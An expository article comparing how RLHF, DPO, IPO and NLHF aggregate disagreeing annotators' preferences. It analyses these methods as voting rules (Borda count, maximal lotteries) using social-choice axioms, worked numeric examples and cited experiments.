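# Judging alignment training methods by axioms and by benchmark scores

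## What does it mean to judge a training algorithm by axioms?

A large language model is first trained to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, its developers train it again on human judgments about which of several answers is better. People often disagree in these judgments, but the developers want a single model, so the training algorithm has to resolve the disagreements somehow. Elections pose the same problem. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has an established way to compare electoral systems. Theorists state a property, called an *axiom*, that any acceptable system should have on every possible set of ballots, then prove which systems have it. Since about 2020, researchers have judged the algorithms that train language models in the same way.

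Developers more often compare algorithms by their results. They train a model with each algorithm and score the models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a marking scheme.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The training data consists of comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two possible responses and picks the better one. Some developers instead ask annotators to rank a longer list of responses, and then usually split the ranking into pairs.

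Next comes a statistical model of the choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo proposed in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at independently in 1952, gives each response $x$ a positive strength $s(x)$ and assumes that

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{s(x)}{s(x)+s(y)}.$$

A response of strength 3 therefore beats a response of strength 1 three times in four. The *reward* of a response is the logarithm of its strength, $r(x) = \log s(x)$, and only differences between rewards affect the prediction. Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood: they look for the rewards that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

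$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))}\right).$$

The reward model is a neural network that computes the reward from the text of the prompt and response, so it can also score responses that no annotator saw.

The last ingredient is the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before preference training. Developers want higher rewards without letting the model wander too far from where it began, so they charge it for departures. The charge is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

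$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives response $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Three training methods combine these parts differently. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a reward model and then train the language model to maximize expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. If training reached the optimum, the model would give each response $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$.

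*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$ plus a constant, so developers can put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model to the comparisons directly.

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) sets up a game between two models instead of assuming that each response has a reward. Each model produces a response, the annotators' preferences determine how often each side wins, and each side receives a penalty of $\tau$ times its own KL divergence from the reference model. The target is the equilibrium of this game, a model that no rival beats on average after both penalties are applied.

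A small $\beta$ can turn a modest lead among the annotators into near-certainty in the trained model. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) gives 0.1 as the default in the paper that introduced DPO. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and their strengths are 3 and 1. The ideal trained model gives the stronger one three times as often as the weaker at $\beta = 1$, but $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as often at $\beta = 0.1$.

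### Why disagreement turns the fit into a vote

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses to a contested moral question, and 60 prefer one while 40 prefer the other. With only these two responses, the Bradley-Terry fit sets the ratio of strengths at 60 to 40, a reward gap of $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. Very different situations could produce this gap. All 100 people might share one view of what makes a good answer, and each might have a 40% chance of picking the wrong one. Or nobody may have made a mistake, and 60 people hold one set of values while 40 hold another. In the first case the gap estimates how the responses compare under the shared view, but in the second it gives the majority's values more weight in the model, and the small $\beta$ then amplifies that difference.

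*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, starts from that shift. The standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When annotators really do disagree, fitting one reward combines their judgments into a single collective preference, but the training objective doesn't show that anyone chose how to combine them. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) argues that the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, defines the voting rule. Developers who choose the usual loss for its statistical convenience are therefore also choosing a voting rule.

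One might hope that any reasonable system would give about the same answer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, have a small example to the contrary. It has 23 voters and three options, here labelled P, Q and R:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | P | P | Q | R | R |
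| Second choice | Q | R | R | P | Q |
| Third choice | R | Q | P | Q | P |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second, so R wins with 25 points to Q's 24 and P's 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is R with six, and passes those ballots to their next choice. P then beats Q by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. P beats Q by 12 to 11, Q beats R by 13 to 10, and R beats P by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest one, P over Q, and Q wins.

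So somebody has to choose among rules, because the ballots don't determine which rule to use. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human preferences, calls this choice a value judgment. Axioms are a way to make that judgment explicit.

### A running example and the basic axioms

A smaller case is enough to define the main terms. One hundred annotators rank three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, to the same prompt:

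| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 60 | *a* over *b* over *c* |
| 40 | *b* over *c* over *a* |

In pairwise comparisons, *a* beats *b* by 60 to 40, *a* beats *c* by 60 to 40, and *b* beats *c* by 100 to 0.

A *profile* is the full record of how each annotator ranked the responses. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes any profile and returns a ranking of the responses, a reward for each response, or a probability for each. These outputs can be compared by sorting responses by reward or probability to get a ranking. For trained language models, Holliday and colleagues add the reference model as an input, because training on the same annotators' rankings can produce different models from different starting points.

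*Anonymity* means that the output does not depend on which annotator gave which ranking. If one of the 60 and one of the 40 swap ballots, the output must stay the same. Conitzer and colleagues point out that developers might have reasons to break even this seemingly uncontroversial requirement, for instance when some evaluators have more experience than others or when one evaluator has influenced another.

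*Pareto optimality* requires that if every annotator prefers *x* to *y*, the output ranks *x* above *y*. All 100 annotators here prefer *b* to *c*, so a Pareto optimal rule ranks *b* above *c*. Every standard voting rule meets this requirement.

*Monotonicity* requires that if someone moves *x* up in their ranking and nothing else changes, *x* must not fall in the output or become less probable. For example, if one of the 40 decides that *a* is better than *c* and switches to *b* over *a* over *c*, then *a*'s position or probability in the output may rise or stay the same, but may not fall.

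*Consistency*, which voting theorists also call reinforcement, is about merging groups. If the annotators hired in March and those hired in April separately yield the same result, then pooling them should yield it too.

A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. In the example it is *a*, with 60 votes against either rival. Many profiles have none. In the simplest such case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses, one third of a group ranks *x* over *y* over *z*, another third ranks *y* over *z* over *x*, and the rest rank *z* over *x* over *y*. Two thirds then prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *z* to *x*, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each individual's ranking is consistent.

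*Pairwise majority consistency* extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to a whole ranking. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must return that ranking. In the example, majorities favour *a* over *b*, *a* over *c* and *b* over *c*, so the rule would have to return *a*, *b*, *c*. Despite its name, this property is separate from consistency in the sense of pooling groups, and a rule can satisfy either without the other.

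Each of these axioms sounds modest on its own, but they are harder to satisfy together. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that only a dictatorship can satisfy one short list of reasonable conditions.

### The argument from legitimate disagreement

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging training methods by axioms that express consensus, fairness and efficiency. It argues that the theory behind maximum likelihood was built for a different situation, in which votes are noisy readings of one truth, as when 100 people are asked which of two summaries contains more factual errors. A good method then recovers the truth as accurately as possible, and maximum likelihood is a natural candidate. In alignment, though, people can disagree because they hold different values or priorities. Such a disagreement has no correct answer, so methods can't be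 judged by how accurately they recover one.

The argument is sound, but it applies to a kind of disagreement that can't be identified from the data. As the 60–40 split showed, a set of comparisons does not show whether the minority erred or dissented, and real datasets surely contain both errors and dissent. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the standard methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, and a developer whose prompts mostly concern working code or correct arithmetic could reasonably keep the statistical view. The Stanford chapter describes a further difficulty, the inversion problem, which is that people's choices need not show their preferences. Annotators get tired over a long session, and their answers shift with mood, framing and the examples they have just seen. Axioms don't address this problem because they only constrain how a rule aggregates a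 given profile. A rule could satisfy every property in the previous section and still faithfully aggregate annotators' mistakes.

A more specific objection to Pareto optimality is that large groups of annotators are hardly ever unanimous, so it matters little what a rule does when they are. Halpern and colleagues reply that a rule that overrides a unanimous preference ignores the strongest signal of consensus a profile can contain. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a more practical reply. They grant that unanimity becomes unlikely with many raters, but point out that in methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where written principles guide the comparisons, each principle can be treated as a voter. With only three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimity is common. If one response is more helpful,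 honest and harmless than another but gets a lower reward, something has plainly gone wrong, and we don't need a theory of legitimate disagreement to see it.

Conitzer and colleagues make a broader case, which grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They ask who should give feedback and in what form, as well as how to combine judgments. They expect that handling these questions with the tools of social choice will make the system fairer, improve its answers on matters of fact (since a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important) and increase public acceptance. The paper has no experiment to support these predictions. It is most useful where it is selective about voting axioms, since some guard against problems that alignment may not have. For example, a rule that nobody can exploit by voting under several false names is useful on the internet, but unnecessary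 at a faculty meeting where people vote by raising their hands. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the norms of democratic voting carry over to AI at all.

Support also comes from statisticians. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, distinguish *empirical* alignment, which fits a system to observed human behaviour, from *prescriptive* alignment, which fits it to axioms fixed in advance. They class both RLHF and DPO as empirical and warn against using them naively. Their best example is transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* should prefer *x* to *z*. People readily endorse this principle but often violate it in experiments, especially when they face many options in a changing situation. A system that copied their choices would copy the inconsistency, even though the same people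 would rather it followed the principle.

The paper objects to learning naively from observed behaviour, not to using benchmarks to measure a finished system. Its own case study uses such measurements to compare two procedures for choosing each next word from the probabilities of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019. An automatic metric of similarity to human-written text favoured the first procedure by 87 to 83, while a metric built from stated criteria, coherence and diversity, favoured the second by 90 to 82. Human evaluators also favoured the second, with 66% finding its text more coherent. Using their preferences as evidence is consistent with the paper's argument, but it shows how hard it is to defend an axiom without at some point asking people what they think of the results. The axioms also apply to different things: transitivity is a standard for one person's preferences, while Pareto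 optimality and the others are standards for a rule that combines the preferences of many people.

### What a proof covers and what a benchmark covers

An axiom applies to every profile, meaning every combination of rankings that annotators could give. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and 100 annotators can split among those six rankings in 96,560,646 ways, even ignoring who gave which ranking. No test set will cover all of these for even one prompt, but a proof can show that an algorithm satisfies the axiom for every profile.

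The proof, however, concerns an idealised rule. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator supplies a complete ranking, whereas real annotators compare a few pairs. This assumption does not weaken a negative result, because a failure with complete information cannot be blamed on missing data. Holliday and colleagues make a larger simplification. When a real model learns that one response is better than another, the probabilities of *other* responses also shift, because the network has learned connections of meaning between them. Their rule deliberately omits these connections, so any bad behaviour that remains must come from the way the rule combines preferences. This is useful for diagnosis but less so for reassurance, because good behaviour in the rule does not guarantee good behaviour in the model. Halpern and colleagues state directly that a reward model can satisfy desirable axioms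 and still produce a language model that does not.

A benchmark has the opposite strengths. It tests the actual model, with all its learned connections, imperfect optimisation and odd training data, and it tests only the prompts that somebody put in. A high score is compatible with terrible behaviour on a profile or prompt outside the sample. The score also reveals little about causes. If a model gives bland answers to divisive questions, the voting rule may be to blame, or the choice of annotators, or the reference model, and a total mark does not separate them. (Benchmarks also have to combine many scores into one, which is itself a kind of voting.)

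An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, think universal guarantees can be too pessimistic, because they rule out methods that would do well on the data people really produce, and too optimistic, because the assumptions behind a proof can fail when the data shift or people game the system. They would rather use axioms to specify what a system should do and to audit it afterwards. Some researchers already build to such a specification. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for fitting reward models that violates Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency less often than the standard Bradley-Terry fit. Comparing how often methods violate an axiom is similar to comparing benchmark scores, which suggests that the two kinds of evidence are easier to combine than their advocates sometimes imply. Holliday and colleagues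 also combine them. They prove which axioms DPO and NLHF can break, then count the violations in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of 1,399 profiles with four responses and about 17 annotators each.

How much these counts matter depends on how one interprets a violation. Holliday and colleagues take two interpretations from earlier work on elections. On one view, a violation is a serious problem only if it happens often enough, so the count from CoVal is what matters and a proof that violations are possible settles very little. On the other, a rule under which a response can do worse by gaining support is flawed in its basic principle, which casts doubt on all its results, including those for profiles where no violation occurs. Holliday and colleagues say the violations should make people humbler about how well DPO and NLHF align models with human preferences, but they stop short of calling either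 method misconceived. Ge and colleagues are similarly restrained. They offer their proofs as a way to examine training methods and don't claim to have outperformed RLHF.

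## Which voting rule does each training method carry out?

RLHF and DPO rank responses by Borda count, provided that every pair of responses is compared equally often, the fitted rewards can take any values, and the reference model gives every response the same probability. NLHF approaches the maximal lottery, which gives all the probability to the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The two rules pick different responses for the 100 annotators in the running example.

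### Why the Bradley-Terry fit follows the Borda score

The *Borda score* of a response is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins. When annotators rank every response, this number equals the response's total under the Borda count. In the running example, *a* scores 60 + 60 = 120, *b* scores 40 + 100 = 140, and *c* scores 40.

Nobody computes these scores during training, but they come in through the calculus of the fit. Suppose annotators compare every pair $n$ times. If we raise the reward $r(x)$ slightly, the log-likelihood changes at a rate equal to $x$'s actual wins minus the wins that the model predicts for $x$. At the best fit no small change helps, so this difference is zero for every response:

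$$B(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} n\,\frac{s(x)}{s(x)+s(y)},$$

where $B(x)$ is the Borda score. Now take two responses $x$ and $z$, and suppose $x$ has the greater strength. The model then predicts that $x$ beats any third response more often than $z$ does, and that $x$ beats $z$ more than half the time. So $x$ has more predicted wins in total. Predicted totals equal actual totals, so $x$ also has the higher Borda score. By the same reasoning, equal strengths mean equal scores, and the two orders are identical.

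Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, proved this equivalence for complete rankings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to RLHF and broadened it to cover *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, a lapse of attention and a private reading of the instructions. Fitting the reward model combines all of these by Borda score, as if each were a voter.

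In their synthetic test of this consequence, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. For options at 0.8 and above, half the people valued the option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so these divisive options had the highest average value. The fitted rewards closely tracked the Borda score and departed from the average value.

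In a second experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on real data from Anthropic, in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained only on the helpfulness data for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. This is good evidence that fitting one model to both kinds of data merges conflicting criteria without anyone deciding how. It is weaker evidence that the merging follows the Borda rule, since many other ways of merging would also produce a rate between the other two.

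In the running example, the fitted strengths are 1 for *a*, about 1.357 for *b* and about 0.289 for *c*. The predictions they give for single pairs are surprisingly bad:

| Pair | Actual wins out of 100 | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 60 | 42.4 |
| *a* over *c* | 60 | 77.6 |
| *b* over *c* | 100 | 82.4 |

Each prediction is off by 17.6 comparisons, and the one for *a* against *b* has the wrong winner. The best fit only has to match the totals, where these errors cancel.

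This profile alone shows that the fit can violate pairwise majority consistency and fail to select a Condorcet winner. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Borda count violates all the majority axioms considered in the paper and satisfies only Pareto optimality.

### Where the Borda result stops

The proof used the same $n$ for every pair. If annotators instead compare *a* with *b* twice as often as they compare the other pairs, *a* has 120 + 60 wins and *b* has 80 + 100, so they tie. With any more *a*–*b* comparisons, *a* moves ahead, even though no annotator has changed their mind. If developers draw the two responses in each pair independently, a weighted version of the result still holds, in which each rival counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with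 two equally large groups of users, where raising one response's share of the data from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses the order of two *other* responses. Whoever decides which responses to compare therefore has some influence on the result.

The proof also changed one reward while holding the others fixed. A neural network computes all its rewards from shared weights, so it may be unable to do this, and a sufficiently restricted reward model can depart from the Borda order. (A mild penalty on large rewards is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues include one in their proof.)

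Sometimes no best fit exists. If one response never loses, raising its strength always increases the likelihood, so no finite value is best. The same happens if the responses split into two sets and nothing in the lower set beats anything in the upper one. In the running example, *b* beats *c* unanimously, but *c* beats *a* on 40 ballots and *a* beats *b* on 60, so the strengths stay finite. Holliday and colleagues found that 1,320 of the 1,399 CoVal profiles have a finite solution.

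Finally, the data must contain the individual judgments. If developers first replace the judgments on each pair with a single majority label, the fit ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each one beats by majority.

### DPO's exact solution

The strengths are still there in DPO. Since $\beta\log(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$ stands in for the reward, $(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))^\beta$ acts as the strength of $x$. The comparisons fix the best strengths up to a common factor. Solving for $\pi$ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

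$$\pi(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, s(x)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, s(z)^{1/\beta}}.$$

RLHF has the same optimum, because $s^{1/\beta}$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ are the same quantity. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) therefore treats the two methods as equivalent in its analysis.

Raising strengths to a power never changes their order, so DPO ranks responses by Borda score when the reference model is uniform. With any other reference model, the ranking may differ. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of *b* over *a* by $1.357^{10}$, or about 21. If the reference model already gives *a* more than 21 times the probability of *b*, then *a* remains more probable after training.

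A factor of 21 is tiny beside the differences found in real models, because the probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of all its words. For one CoVal prompt, Mistral Nemo, an open model from 2024, gives the four responses relative probabilities of about $6 \times 10^{-19}$, $10^{-14}$, almost 1, and $3 \times 10^{-7}$. With only two responses, one that starts out $10^{19}$ times less likely than the other would need the support of at least 99 annotators in 100 to overtake it at $\beta = 0.1$.

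On most CoVal prompts, the annotators hardly affect the outcome. Holliday and colleagues computed DPO's solution for three base models, which are trained only to predict text. The annotators' rankings shifted at least 0.01 of the total probability between responses in only 154 to 199 of the 1,320 profiles, depending on the model. Calling DPO "the Borda rule" therefore correctly describes the direction in which the annotators push the model, but is often misleading about where the model ends up.

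Holliday and colleagues tested the formula in the case it was made for by running DPO separately on each profile that shifts the probabilities. The trained models' probabilities closely matched the formula. When they trained one model, Qwen2.5, on all 154 of its profiles together, the gaps between the formula and the trained probabilities were clearly larger, because training on one prompt also affected the responses to others. Developers train on many thousands of prompts at once, so I'd read the formula as an account of how the votes on one prompt combine, not as a forecast of a finished model.

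There is also a method that stays closer to Borda. *Identity preference optimization* (IPO) replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared error. Holliday and colleagues show that its offline version, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, carries out a *proportional Borda* rule:

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\eta B(x)}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\lambda m n},$$

where $m$ is the number of responses, $n$ the number of annotators and $\lambda$ IPO's own setting for how closely to follow the reference model. Under this rule, the ratio between two responses depends only on their own Borda scores and their reference probabilities. Under DPO it also depends on the scores of the remaining responses, since the strengths come from one joint fit. The difference looks technical, but because of it DPO breaks some axioms about adding voters that proportional Borda satisfies.

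### NLHF and the maximal lottery

NLHF's solution has no such closed form, because the probabilities appear on both sides of the equation. Suppose first that the opponent's model is fixed. A player in the game then faces an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward of a response is its win rate against that opponent, and the best reply is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\text{win rate}/\tau}$. At the equilibrium both players use the same model $\pi$, so each response competes against the model's own output:

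$$\pi(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{m_x(\pi)/(2\tau)}}{\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{m_z(\pi)/(2\tau)}}.$$

Here $m_x(\pi)$ is the expected margin of $x$ against a response drawn from $\pi$. A margin is the share of annotators who prefer $x$ minus the share who prefer the other response, so it runs from −1 to 1. The 2 appears because a margin is twice the win rate, minus 1. For any positive $\tau$, exactly one model solves this equation.

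A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1, since any other distribution would lose to it on average. In the symmetric three-way cycle from the previous section, the maximal lottery gives each response probability one third.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that NLHF without any penalty has the maximal lottery as its solution. With the penalty, NLHF approaches one as $\tau$ goes to zero, and the proof by Holliday and colleagues is short. Since neither player can gain by switching from the equilibrium $\pi$ to another model $\nu$,

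$$\sum_{x,y} \pi(x)\,\nu(y)\,m(x,y) \;\ge\; 2\tau\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right],$$

where $m(x,y)$ is the margin of $x$ over $y$. On the left is $\pi$'s expected margin over $\nu$. If the reference model gives every response some probability, the divergences on the right cannot exceed a fixed bound, so the whole right side shrinks to zero along with $\tau$. What remains is a distribution with an expected margin of at least zero against every rival, which is the definition of a maximal lottery.

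How small $\tau$ has to be depends on the reference model. If there are only two responses and the reference model makes one $10^{19}$ times less likely than the other, then at $\tau = 0.01$ about 94 in 100 annotators must prefer that response for training to make it the more likely one. In a maximal lottery, a bare majority would be enough.

At the other extreme, a large $\tau$ keeps $\pi$ close to the reference model. If that model is uniform, each response is in effect compared with all the others equally, and its average margin is a rescaled Borda score. (*An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* gives the conversion between margin-based scores and the usual points.) So with a heavy enough penalty, NLHF also ranks by Borda score, though it then hardly changes the probabilities. In the running example, the ranking switches at $\tau \approx 0.43$, where *a* and *b* each get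 40%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* reports experiments with values from 0.005 to 0.02, well within the range where NLHF follows the majority.

Training matches the NLHF formula less closely than the DPO formula. Holliday and colleagues repeated their experiment with Nash-MD, a training algorithm for NLHF, and found that its results agreed well with the formula overall, with some extreme exceptions. In certain cases the formula gives nearly all the probability to a response that annotators strongly support but that is very unlikely under the reference model. Nash-MD instead moved the probability to another response that had been more likely at the start, and changing the training settings did not fix this. Holliday and colleagues reasonably conclude that proofs about NLHF's ideal solution are weak support for using Nash-MD.

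### Two answers from the same annotators

With a uniform reference model and typical settings, the methods give these results on the running example:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice of | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Last choice of | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Borda score | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 4.5% | 95.5% | about 0% |
| Offline IPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| NLHF, $\tau = 0.01$ | 99.99% | 0.005% | 0.005% |

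Of the 100 annotators, 60 put *a* first and the other 40 put it last. DPO almost always gives *b*, while NLHF almost always gives *a*.

The Borda rule explains why *b* comes first under DPO, but its 95% share depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the same strengths give *b* 51%, *a* 38% and *c* 11%. Under NLHF, *b* and *c* get almost the same probability even though every annotator prefers *b* to *c*. Both lose to *a* by 60 to 40, and the model produces *a* nearly every time, so the comparison between *b* and *c* has little effect on their probabilities.

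Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this profile on a language model, with colours as the responses. Three fifths of a simulated population preferred blue to red to green, and the rest preferred red to green to blue, so blue corresponds to *a* and red to *b*. They generated 2,048 comparisons and trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Standard RLHF gave nearly all the probability to red, while a self-play method from the same family as NLHF gave nearly all of it to blue. When they removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue. In a three-way preference cycle, the self-play method gave each colour about a third of the probability, while RLHF settled on green every time, only because of chance in training.

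The experiment confirms that the mathematical result holds for a neural network, but it uses single-word responses and simulated annotators, so it provides little evidence about ordinary prompts and can't show how often real annotators produce such a profile. With only two responses, the conflict disappears because the Borda winner and the majority winner are the same.

### Majority rule or broad acceptability?

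Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the choice of red as a plain failure. They argue that when most people put one response first, the model should return it. Many readers will share this intuition. If the model returns *b*, 60 people out of 100 would vote to replace it with *a*, so it is hard to call *b* the will of the group.

But nobody ranks *b* last, while a model that always says *a* gives 40 people the response they like least. Borda's rule has had serious defenders on grounds like these. In *The Optimal Ranking Method Is the Borda Count*, Saari (1985) compared it with other ranking methods and favored it. MacIver (2016) illustrates its appeal with an example that supposes that each annotator approves of either their top response or their top two, choosing between these at random. On average *b* then gets 70 approvals, from all 40 people who rank it first and half of the 60 who rank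 it second, while *a* gets 60. With any number of responses and a random cut-off in each ranking, the response with the most expected approvals is the Borda winner.

Responses can also be ranked by average utility, or how well off they make people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches this ranking if individual tastes vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response. That condition fails where disagreement matters most. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and find information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, slightly annoying. For a minority, it may decide whether they can afford to go. Comparisons record which response someone prefers but not by how much, so the response with the Pell Grant information loses. Majority rule gives the same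 result when there are only two options.

The running example has the same gap. If the 60 find *b* almost as good as *a*, then *b* is the better compromise. If they find *b* hardly better than *c*, and the 40 don't much mind what they get, then *a* does more good. The rankings are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people always pick the response they value more, no method can reliably rank responses by average utility from comparisons alone. Anyone arguing from average welfare therefore needs either richer data or an assumption about how people choose. Gölz and colleagues make such an assumption, and their worst-case guarantees favour NLHF.

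Borda's rule is also easy to manipulate. If 21 of the 60 who favour *a* falsely claimed to prefer *c* to *b*, *b*'s score would fall to 119 and *a* would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators in RLHF have this kind of incentive to misreport. The risk seems minor for paid annotators with no stake in the answer, but larger for public consultations on contested questions.

The objection to Borda's rule that I find hardest to answer is that removing *c* can change the winner, even though nobody ranks *c* first and everybody ranks it below *b*. Without *c*, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ goes from giving *b* 95% to giving *a* 98%. Defenders can reply that *c* carries information, since the 40 place it between *b* and *a* and so reveal something about how far apart those two are for them. That reply is reasonable in an election with a settled list of candidates, but in alignment the list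 is largely an accident. An and Du cite an observation by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that a language model's possible outputs form a vast space instead of a short ballot, and that the model changes while developers are still collecting data. Sampling therefore determines which third response the annotators see, and under Borda's rule that response can decide between the other two.

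## Does more support for a response always make it more likely?

DPO always makes a response more likely when existing annotators move it up in their rankings. Under NLHF, the same change can make the response less likely, at the settings its developers used. With either method, adding an annotator who ranks a response first can make the trained model less likely to give it.

### What the Bradley-Terry fit guarantees

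The earliest results concern the fit without a reference model. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the rankings that maximum likelihood produces when every option has its own unrestricted reward. They were interested in public decisions. In one project they discuss, crowdworkers judged which of two kidney patients should get a transplant, and researchers fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers. Pooling many people's answers weakens the usual statistical justification for the model, so they looked to axioms for another.

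Their main result is a strong form of monotonicity: adding a comparison in which *x* beats *y* never lowers the reward of *x* relative to any other response, and never raises the reward of *y* relative to any other response. This is true however unevenly the comparisons cover the pairs. Holliday and colleagues extend the result to DPO, which multiplies each reference probability by a power of the response's strength. If *x* gains strength relative to all its rivals, its probability can't fall, whatever $\beta$ and the reference model are.

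The fit is also Pareto optimal, as Noothigattu and colleagues define it. It never puts *y* above *x* if *x* wins all their comparisons and also wins more often and loses less often than *y* against every third response. If it did, swapping their two rewards would make the data more probable, so it would not be the best fit. The definition includes third responses because the first condition alone would force a three-way tie when *x* beats *y* 100 times, *y* beats *z* once and *z* beats *x* once.

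This version depends on which responses each annotator compares. In the running example, all 100 annotators prefer *b* to *c*. Suppose the developers never show those two side by side, so the data don't record that preference, and have everyone compare each of them with *a* instead. *b* and *c* then each win 40 of 100 comparisons, and the fit gives them equal rewards.

Majorities have no such guarantee, as the running example showed, and monotonicity is the reason. Each further win of *b* over *c* also raises *b* relative to *a*, and after enough of them *b* overtakes *a*, even if a majority prefers *a* to *b*. When Noothigattu and colleagues sampled three-option datasets uniformly from those with a clear majority order, the Bradley-Terry fit violated pairwise majority consistency in 16.6% of them. Real annotators don't answer uniformly at random, so this figure measures the share of possible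 datasets affected, not the chance that an actual dataset is affected.

### How NLHF can penalise support

Here is a profile of 100 annotators with a majority cycle:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | *x* over *y* over *z* |
| 10 | *y* over *x* over *z* |
| 30 | *y* over *z* over *x* |
| 35 | *z* over *x* over *y* |

*x* beats *y* by 60 to 40, *y* beats *z* by 65 to 35, and *z* beats *x* by 65 to 35. In a three-way cycle like this, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, because only those probabilities give every response an expected margin of zero against the lottery. The margin is 30 between *y* and *z*, 30 between *x* and *z*, and 20 between *x* and *y*, so *x* gets 37.5%, *y* gets 37.5% and *z* gets 25%.

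Now suppose the ten annotators in the second row change their minds and put *x* above *y*. The margin of *x* over *y* doubles to 40 and nothing else changes. The new lottery gives *x* 30%, *y* 30% and *z* 40%, so *x* loses 7.5 points to *z* even though ten annotators moved *x* up and nobody moved *z*. NLHF with a uniform reference model and $\tau = 0.01$ behaves almost the same way, with *x* falling from 36% to 31%.

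This happens because each response competes against the model's own output. When *x* beats *y* more heavily, the model gives *y* less often. Since *y* beats *z*, the model then gives *z* more often, and *x* can become less likely because it loses to *z*.

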